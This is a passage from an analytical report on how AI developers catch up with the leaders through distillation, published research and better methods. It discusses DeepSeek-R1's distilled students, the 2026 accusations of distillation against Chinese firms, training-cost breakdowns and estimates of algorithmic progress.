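Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that idea more carefully in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT and two other public sources, and finetuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of them. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's and judged around 70% of the best model's answers to be as good or better.

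On tests with known answers, the students had gained almost nothing. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia:

| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made both models worse at recalling facts. Training on questions similar to the test helped a lot, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, which scored 31. On other tests, including programming, adding more conversations did little or nothing, while starting from a larger base model steadily improved the results.

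The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. GPT-4 judged 98% of the student's answers to have an authoritative tone, up from 57% before training. Raters who lacked the time or expertise to check the facts probably mistook the confident tone for accuracy, which casts doubt on the Alpaca and Vicuna comparisons too.

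Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models, because a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and a little finetuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. But they wrote that if a developer already had a strong base model, imitation could replace expensive examples written by people, and more advanced ways of collecting the teacher's answers might work better than theirs.

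### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek published much stronger results in January 2025 with R1, a model that writes out long working before it answers and that learned to do so largely through reinforcement learning. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company's researchers collected about 800,000 samples with the model and finetuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. The table shows the percentage of problems that each Qwen model solved at the first attempt:

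| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

Distillation gave the smallest student, which fits on a phone, skill at mathematics but not the general ability of a larger model. It easily beat GPT-4o on AIME and MATH-500, which consist of competition mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, it did only a little better than guessing, and on a programming test it solved 16.9% of the problems, compared with GPT-4o's 32.9%.

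DeepSeek also checked whether the 32-billion-parameter Qwen could have learned as much without a teacher. It trained the same base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version, and scored lower on the other three tests. For a small model, distillation worked better and took much less computation. However, DeepSeek tested only its own reinforcement learning recipe, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

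A base model's pretraining data may also have included worked solutions written by a reasoning model. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched the first reasoning model, o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finetuned version. So a small model can learn some of this kind of reasoning by trial and error, without a reasoning model to copy.

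### Why R1's students learned more than ChatGPT's

The main difference was probably what the examples contained. An Alpaca example was an instruction with a short answer. Examples from R1 averaged around 5,000 tokens and included the working, with false starts and corrections. A student model can learn from such text how to approach a problem, check a result and go back when it is wrong. It can use these methods on problems it hasn't seen, whereas a fact about one country doesn't help with a question about another.

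A program can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, so DeepSeek could sample several solutions and throw out the wrong ones. The people who gathered ChatGPT conversations had no easy way to remove ChatGPT's mistakes.

The student models were also better to begin with. Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, compared with 1 trillion for the two LLaMA models trained on ChatGPT's answers. DeepSeek's results suggest that the base model matters even when the teacher and the examples stay the same. The distilled Qwen with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, while a distilled Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0%.

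Finally, the two groups tested different things. Gudibande's team got its worst results on factual recall and its best when the training questions resembled the test. DeepSeek both trained and tested its student models on reasoning problems. The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Nobody has separated these four differences in a single experiment, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

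### How much computation distillation might save

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that distillation can give a developer "several-fold" gains in compute efficiency. A developer would then need several times less computation to reach the same ability. The estimate appeared in April as part of a longer argument about whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete, and it rests on three pieces of evidence:

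| Evidence | Apparent gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen2.5 models | Several times less pretraining compute for the same score on GPQA; hundreds of times less or more on MATH | Depends heavily on the test |
| Ai2's Olmo 3 | Beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens | Distillation was only one part of the training |
| OpenAI's "mini" models | Perhaps several times fewer parameters for slightly worse results | OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes |

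The three gains are in different units (compute, tokens and parameters) that can't be converted exactly. Epoch AI treats the Olmo figure as an upper limit. It bases its estimate for the mini models partly on their speed and partly on votes by users, who preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially ones that require a lot of knowledge.

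Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text, compared with the 18 trillion used to pretrain Qwen2.5. But distillation replaces only part of the training that follows pretraining, so it saves far less than one would expect from those figures.

There also seems to be a limit to how much a small student can learn. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Epoch AI's comparison lists the smaller figure, which makes the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student look nearly as large as its teacher. R1 can store knowledge in all 671 billion parameters, which may be why the student falls further behind on science questions than on MATH.

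Nathan Lambert, who compiled the timeline of open models, also argues that a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts, to reason well in many environments. Epoch AI accepts this argument. A teacher's transcripts mostly show what a strong model does after its own previous steps, but a weaker model makes different mistakes and has to learn to recover from them. The developer therefore still needs the practice environments, the software to run them and the computing power. Lambert does think that a very large set of Claude's answers could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

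### The accusations of 2026

American officials and companies began to suspect DeepSeek of distillation before R1 came out. According to Just Security, an online journal, Microsoft's researchers in 2024 saw people they believed were connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. When R1 appeared, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

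In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to a House of Representatives committee accusing Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities, according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February with figures for three companies. The last column of the table is a rough calculation based on Epoch AI's estimate that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges. The figures for the other two companies assume the same number of tokens per exchange.

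| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewordings | 1 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, vision | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and use of tools | 100 billion |

Anthropic said that it had identified the companies with high confidence from technical records. It said that details of the requests it attributed to Moonshot matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers, which could supply the reward signal for reinforcement learning.

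All this broke Anthropic's terms of service, but Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use on their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation within a longer debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

The US government took up the complaint in April. In a memo reported on by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. That spring the State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, in a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to TechRadar, the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied the accusations and said Beijing attached great importance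 to protecting intellectual property.

On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made the broadest accusation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) to the list. It described distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said that they had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness. It also named particular models, saying for example that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

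China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The spokesperson added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) objected that the American agencies had provided no evidence. It is unclear from the ministry's reply whether China denies that the six companies trained on American models' answers or only denies that they did anything wrong.

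### What the accusations show about particular models

There is good reason to believe Chinese companies have distilled American models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported it, and Helen Toner, who directs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, called the evidence strong. But in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said public information did not show how much distillation had helped Chinese developers. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and said it can speed up or replace some stages of building a model but cannot copy a whole model.

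That was in April, and the September advisory says nearly the opposite. The agencies may well have seen intelligence that Toner had not. But they published no logs, data samples or measurements, so outsiders can't check the claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work.

Some details in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory also need explaining. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so they can't have contributed to the original model, though they could have contributed to later updates. One of the eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the advisory gives. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that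 lets anyone use them commercially.

The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a model gained. A billion tokens from Claude would be less than 0.01 per cent of a large model's pretraining data, but a quarter of the amount needed to distil R1, and well-chosen examples matter far more in post-training than ordinary web text does. The gain also depends on what the developer already had. Claude's answers help a company less if it can produce similar ones with its own reinforcement learning.

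To measure the effect of Claude's answers on Kimi K3, Moonshot would have to train the model twice, with and without those answers, and compare the results. Nobody has published such a test for any of the accused companies' models. The number of months by which these models trail the leaders doesn't show the effect either, because a company has to wait for a rival's product to be released whether it trains on the product's answers or sees what the product can do and works out its own way to match it.

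### Inkling learned from Kimi

American developers also distill Chinese models. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released an open-weight model called Inkling. Its developers drew on DeepSeek's design and used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in post-training.

Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token. Each expert layer chooses among 256 experts, as in DeepSeek-V3, and also has a few shared experts that process every token. Other parts of the design differ from DeepSeek-V3's. Inkling learns how much the distance between two tokens should affect their attention score, instead of using rotary embeddings. Five out of every six layers attend only to nearby tokens. The model also takes in pictures and sound as well as text.

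Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the 6ND rule, this took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice as many as Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2 and K2.5 together. So the company didn't use Kimi to avoid pretraining, the most expensive stage. Another model's answers are a cheap source of worked examples to train on before reinforcement learning, which is slow when the model rarely succeeds. Later training can then change much of what the model learned from them. It is unclear how much worse Inkling would have been without Kimi's data, and the effect of Claude's answers on Kimi is equally unclear.

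Thinking Machines trained Inkling on text generated by Kimi K2.5, which is technically much the same as what Moonshot allegedly did with Claude. But Thinking Machines had permission, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so the American company could run the model on its own computers and generate as much text as it liked. Inkling therefore depends on an open release, unlike a model trained on the answers of a closed product such as Claude.

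A model trained on an open model's answers can also learn indirectly from closed models. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot has been distilling Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi K2.5, which came out in early 2026, may have originally come from those models. Thinking Machines would have had no way to tell which of Kimi K2.5's answers these were.

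### Should American open-weight developers distil too?

The case for distillation is mostly that it saves computation. If it really reduces the computation needed by several times, an American developer that refuses to use it gives up a large advantage to Chinese rivals. Some American developers already use it. Olmo 3, which is as open as any large model, was trained partly by distillation. Start-ups also have an interest in the question, and Chen and Li report that nearly 200 have urged the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

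The strongest teachers are closed American models, and their owners' terms generally forbid customers to use the answers to build competing products. Taori and colleagues ruled out commercial use of Alpaca partly for this reason. Ignoring the terms is riskier for an American company, which could be sued at home, than for a company in Beijing. Toner notes that academics often distil commercial models for research and that this is widely accepted as long as they don't build a commercial rival. A company that wants to follow the terms has to use an open-weight teacher. The best of those are Chinese, so the terms push American open-weight developers towards Kimi and DeepSeek.

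Using a Chinese model as the teacher brings its own problems, because the student model also picks up the teacher's weaknesses and biases. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid such subjects. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers might avoid them too. Such flaws matter less for mathematics and code, where a developer can check the answers, than for history or politics.

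Gudibande and colleagues also raised a scientific objection, that some research questions become hard to answer when an unexplained model has shaped the training data. For instance, someone who studies how a fully open model learned to reason can inspect every document it trained on and still not know why the teacher model wrote what it did. Gudibande and colleagues expected a student that only imitates its teacher to perform, at best, about as well as the teacher. A developer that wants to lead would eventually have to go beyond imitation, for example with the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek left out of its distilled models.

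Efforts to stop Chinese distillation could also affect this choice. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. If a company does this by mistake to a university group or an ordinary customer, they get worse answers without being told. Toner warned that measures against distillation would probably also affect some legitimate users, and could make American products harder to use and less competitive.

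## How much does published work lower the cost of catching up?

A developer that never trains on a rival's answers or starts from a rival's weights can still save money by using published results to skip some experiments. How much it saves depends on what share of a model's cost goes to working out what to train, rather than to the training itself. Developers often publish the cost of the training but seldom the cost of the research before it.

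### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known price for a language model is about $5.6 million, for DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024. In the model's technical report, DeepSeek (2024) counted the hours its Nvidia H800 processors had spent on each stage and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
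| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The GPU-hours reported for V3 are believable. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so by the 6ND rule its pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the reported hours, each processor averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well within what an H800 can do. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to the model and gives a similar figure of about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

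But $5.6 million covers only the price of renting processors for the runs that produced the released model. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. V3's attention method and expert design, for example, came from DeepSeek-V2, a complete model with its own costs. During post-training, DeepSeek also distilled reasoning into V3 from an early model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't list the cost of training that model.

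Staff and hardware purchases are further costs. A hundred researchers at $150,000 each would cost $15 million a year, nearly three times as much as the run. The rental price covers a share of the hardware's cost, but a company that buys its processors must pay the full price upfront. DeepSeek used 2,048 processors, which would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, outside estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

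The $294,000 in that headline is the cost DeepSeek later gave for R1, its reasoning model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) disclosed it in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. The total includes $202,000 for R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, $10,000 for creating finetuning data, and $82,000 for R1 itself. All of this work started from V3's base model, and the total excludes the cost of pretraining V3. It also excludes experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which the team ran on older processors and which gave them the confidence to try the method on a model twenty times larger.

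Prices for other models can be just as incomplete. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists $530,000 for MiniMax-M1. That covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 processors. Before that, MiniMax had continued pretraining the model on 7.5 trillion tokens, which would have cost about $3.4 million at V3's speed and price.

People often compare these figures with much broader ones. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) compares R1's training cost, given as under $6 million, with a forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion for leading models, and concludes that DeepSeek needed about a thousandth of the money. But the forecast was for the much larger training runs that leading developers expected to do by 2025 or 2026, while R1 was catching up with a model from 2024. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI's "foundational model training" had cost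 "much more" than $100 million, as quoted by CTV News, but this is also hard to compare with DeepSeek's figure because he may have been counting experiments.

### Most of the computing goes on experiments

Ai2's *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what it takes to develop a model. It adds up the processor time behind Olmo 3, a fully open family with models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. It separates the runs that produced the released models from development, which includes failed runs, ablations, and searches for good settings and data mixtures.

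| Stage | GPU-hours, millions | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 | 68.5% |
| Further training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 2.48 | 97.5% |
| Supervised finetuning | 0.30 | 92.9% |
| Training on pairs of answers | 0.07 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 8.34 | 82.2% |

At DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour, the final runs would have cost $3.0 million and the development $13.7 million. Ai2's researchers had earlier put development at about half of the total, for models whose training was mostly pretraining. Morrison and colleagues attribute development's larger share to the number of training stages, since each needs its own settings and data worked out. Their total excludes another 4.9 million hours that Ai2 spent generating training data on a different kind of processor.

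Ai2 is a research institute, and its staff presumably run some experiments because the answers interest them. A company in a hurry might run fewer. However, the available figures for companies look much the same. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the documents that MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) published when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. These state what each company spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared them with an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

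| Company | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The last column is much less certain than the one before it. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations it took to train each released model, then converted those counts to dollars by assuming how efficiently the processors ran and what an hour of processor time cost. Their estimate for a single MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a range from 6.4% to 23.5%. Zhipu's share may be too high, because its spending figure covers rented computing but not the processors the company owns.

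The shares are also shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation, because processors sit idle more often during experiments, both between failed jobs and while people look for mistakes.

Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, estimates that research and development uses about 80% of the compute behind a leading model, "with meaningful error bars". He bases this on the Olmo and Epoch AI studies, so it is a fair summary of them rather than an independent measurement. The true figure could easily be 75% or 90%, and it may be changing. The OpenAI estimate is for 2024, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds for 2026.

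Research computing is only part of what a company spends. Epoch AI infers from projections made in December 2025 that Anthropic's total expenses for the year were about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on training models. Published research does little to reduce the rest, which includes the cost of serving customers.

### A simple model of the saving

Suppose that a leader spends 80 units on experiments and 20 on the final run. A follower reads what the leader and others have published and avoids a fraction s of the experiments. Its cost is

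cost = 80 × (1 − s) + 20

| Fraction avoided, s | Experiments | Final run | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.9 | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6-fold |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5-fold |

A follower that knew everything in advance would still have to train the model, so free knowledge can cut its costs to no less than a fifth of the leader's. Even avoiding half the experiments would leave it paying 60% of what the leader paid.

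The maximum saving is 1 divided by the final training run's share of the cost, and nobody knows that share well. The maximum is 5.6-fold with Olmo 3's share of 17.8% and about tenfold with OpenAI's estimated 9.6%.

The formula assumes that the follower's final run costs as much as the leader's. Reused weights and distillation can make it cheaper, and so can better methods. If better methods divide the cost of the final run by g, the formula becomes

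cost = 80 × (1 − s) + 20/g

DeepSeek-V3 is a good example of a large g. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out five months earlier and used all its 405 billion parameters for each of 15.6 trillion training tokens. By the 6ND rule, training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, over eleven times as many as V3, yet DeepSeek reported that V3 was the stronger model. Most of the difference in operations comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek had partly taken from published work. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the methods a little, because the two companies also used different data.

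With g = 10 and s = 1, the follower needs 2 units, a fiftyfold saving. If s falls to 0.5, it needs 42 units, a saving of only 2.4-fold, because it still has to run half the leader's experiments. If the new methods also make those experiments ten times more efficient, it needs (40 + 20)/10 = 6 units, a saving of nearly seventeenfold.

Better methods make it cheaper for every developer, including the leader, to reach a given level of ability. They help a follower match the leader's earlier models, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap, because the leader can use them in its next model.

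### What the followers' budgets show

If followers avoid many of the leader's experiments, the final run should be a larger share of their budgets. In the first version of the model, a follower that avoids half the experiments spends 33% of its money on the final run, and one that avoids nine-tenths spends 71%. The estimated shares are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Zhipu, so both spend far more on experiments than on final runs.

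With OpenAI's split as the starting point instead of 80 and 20, MiniMax's share would mean that it avoided about 64% of the experiments, relative to the size of its final runs. The figure is about 24% for both Zhipu and MiniMax without its video models. Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a higher share to final runs than the leader. They thought MiniMax fitted this pattern and Zhipu did not, but that three companies with such wide error bars were too few to confirm or rule it out.

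In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI concludes more firmly from the same companies that learning from others has not been enough to remove their experimental costs. That is right, but it doesn't tell us how much learning has reduced those costs. Suppose a leader spends 80 units on experiments and 20 on its final run. A follower that avoids three-quarters of the experiments and has methods that cut the cost of its final run by three-quarters would spend 20 and 5. Both companies would spend 80% of their money on experiments, although the follower's total bill would be a quarter of the leader's.

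The absolute amounts therefore matter more than the shares. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on research computing as MiniMax did and 23 times as much as Zhipu. Free knowledge alone can't explain gaps that large. Given how OpenAI divided its spending, such knowledge could cut the cost by at most about tenfold, and both followers clearly paid for many experiments of their own. Better methods and distillation may have contributed, but OpenAI was also making better models, developing more products and researching models it had not yet released. Nobody can say how much Zhipu saved without an estimate of what it would have cost OpenAI to make only what Zhipu made.

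### Why followers still experiment

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal described the likely reason in a management paper, *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They argue that a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. A firm builds this ability, which they call absorptive capacity, partly by doing its own research, so they expect firms that do research to make better use of other people's.

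They had put the idea into an equation the year before:

z = M + γ × (θR + T)

Here z is the knowledge a firm gains, M is its own research, R is its rivals' research, θ is the fraction of R that becomes available to others, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with M. Publication raises θ, but a firm that does no research has a γ near zero and gains little from it.

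Published work lets a follower skip some experiments, so it can spend less on research. But it also gives the follower a reason to spend more, because running experiments helps a firm use outside results, and publication gives it more of them to use. A follower with a large research budget may therefore still depend heavily on published work.

Developers of open-weight models have had to do a lot of research to test published methods and make them work. Zhipu's engineers didn't have to invent latent attention or Muon, but they had to find out why the two worked badly together. DeepSeek's engineers took the idea of hyper-connections from published work, but they had to make them stable in a large model.

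The cost model can include this testing. Suppose that confirming and adapting a published result costs a fraction v of what it cost to discover:

cost = 80 × (1 − s) + 80 × s × v + 20

If v is a quarter, a follower that can find every result it needs in print spends 0 + 20 + 20 = 40 units. Its saving falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold, and it spends as much on experiments as on the final run. No good measurement of v exists for language models. It presumably varies widely, since checking a new activation function is much cheaper than getting reinforcement learning to work on a trillion-parameter model.

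An experienced team may not even need a full publication. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team produced a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the main features of the design, because DeepMind had not yet published the detailed architecture or training method. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half as much computation to train. But David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which led the work, had been predicting protein structures for more than twenty years, and newcomers with the same outline would surely have taken longer.

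### What imitation costs in other industries

Imitators in older industries also had to pay for a good deal of development. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, collected data from American firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. Costs varied widely. In about half the cases the imitator's cost was either below 40% of the innovator's or above 90%, and in about one case in seven it was at least as high as the innovator's. Mansfield and his co-authors attributed the expensive cases largely to know-how that the innovator had gained through experience and that no patent disclosed.

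In the simple cost model, a follower that pays 65% of the leader's cost has avoided about 44% of the experiments. The comparison is loose because Mansfield's figures include factories, equipment and the cost of bringing the product to market. An imitator in the 1970s could buy a rival's product and take it apart, but it rarely got a detailed report on how to make one. A developer that wants to match DeepSeek-V3 has the report, the weights and a public program that runs the model, so it should be able to spend less than 65% of what the leader did. But the leaders in AI replace their models within months, so a follower that takes 70% as long as the leader did may finish with an outdated model.

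Economists have also estimated what firms in general gain from one another's research. Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. That is a substantial benefit from research the firm didn't pay for, but market value doesn't measure research costs. Epoch AI doubts that effects of this size could make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power.

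### Testing ideas for one another

Lambert argues that Chinese developers share the cost of experiments by publishing very thorough technical reports and deliberately exchanging knowledge, so one company's tests reduce the risk for the others. If research takes most of the compute, avoiding duplicate tests could let these companies keep building competitive models for longer than outsiders expect.

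Companies could save a lot by sharing results. Suppose four companies each need the same 80 units of experiments, plus 20 units for a final run. If they divided the experiments evenly and shared every result, each would use 80/4 + 20 = 40 units instead of 100. If only half the results were useful to the other companies, each would use 40 units for its own experiments, 10 for its share of the common ones and 20 for the final run, or 70 in total.

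There is good evidence that published work saves other developers some effort. Zhipu and DeepSeek adopted the Muon optimizer after Moonshot had tested it, and other developers similarly adopted DeepSeek's attention design. Developers sometimes publish their failures too, which can save readers as much work as successes do. DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that rewarding individual reasoning steps and searching through a tree of partial solutions did not work well for DeepSeek. Ai2 argues that fully open models help in a similar way, because others can reuse the data, methods and intermediate versions that a closed developer would keep private.

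However, the companies don't plan their experiments together. Each usually learns what another has tested when the report comes out, often after running similar tests itself. One company's result may also not hold for another, because each fits its model to its own processors, data and software. Lambert says this is why Chinese developers have not agreed on one shared base model, which would save far more.

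He also points out that companies often take public software, improve it and keep the improved version private. As of May 2026, no fully open recipe existed for reinforcement learning on large mixture-of-experts models, so every developer had to work out much of that expensive stage on its own. Each company also has a reason to wait for others to run experiments, since the company that runs one pays for all of it and its rivals get the result free.

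Closed laboratories read the same reports, but Lambert thinks they gain less from them because they are some months ahead and have probably tried many of the ideas already. Epoch AI puts more weight on knowledge flowing both ways, and doubts that copying helps companies with little computing power much more than it helps those with a lot. Lambert's argument better explains how Chinese developers save money compared with working alone than how they could overtake the leaders.

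The figures for Zhipu's spending stop in June 2025, four months after Moonshot published its tests of Muon and before Kimi K2 came out. They leave out most of the exchanges described here, so Zhipu's low share of spending on final runs is weak evidence against him.

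## How much progress comes from shared knowledge?

Better methods can greatly reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, beat Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the training compute. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how fast methods improve across the field. Their results are relevant to open-weight models because a developer can learn shared methods by reading, but has to rediscover private ones or do without them.

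### How researchers measure better methods

Researchers measure the quality of a training method by the computation it saves, because they can't observe it directly. If a new model matches an old one with half the training compute, methods have improved twofold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, compares this measure with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Both are leftovers, so they include the effects of anything the researcher didn't count. For language models that includes better training data, so the measure's usual name, algorithmic progress, is a little misleading.

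Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured by how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They began with the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, in which the prediction error L falls as the number of parameters N and training tokens D grow:

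L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants. Ho's team then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if the developer buys no more processors. The team fitted the formula to the 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or 2.7, each year, which people usually round to three. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly factors of 6.3 to 1.8.

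The team's central estimates imply that better methods produced a gain of about 22,000 times over the nine years to 2023, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. The team attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to compute. The transformer alone gave a gain equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute, or nearly two years of progress, though the interval for that estimate ran from 3 to 46 times.

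The 22,000-fold difference in efficiency is an extrapolation that Ho and colleagues warned against taking literally, and they never observed two models that far apart. Compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. They also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since called that assumption clearly false and accepted that the true rate might be much slower or faster. The data came from about 200 papers, but the threefold figure covers every improvement behind the results, whether or not the developer explained it.

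### Two papers account for most of the gain

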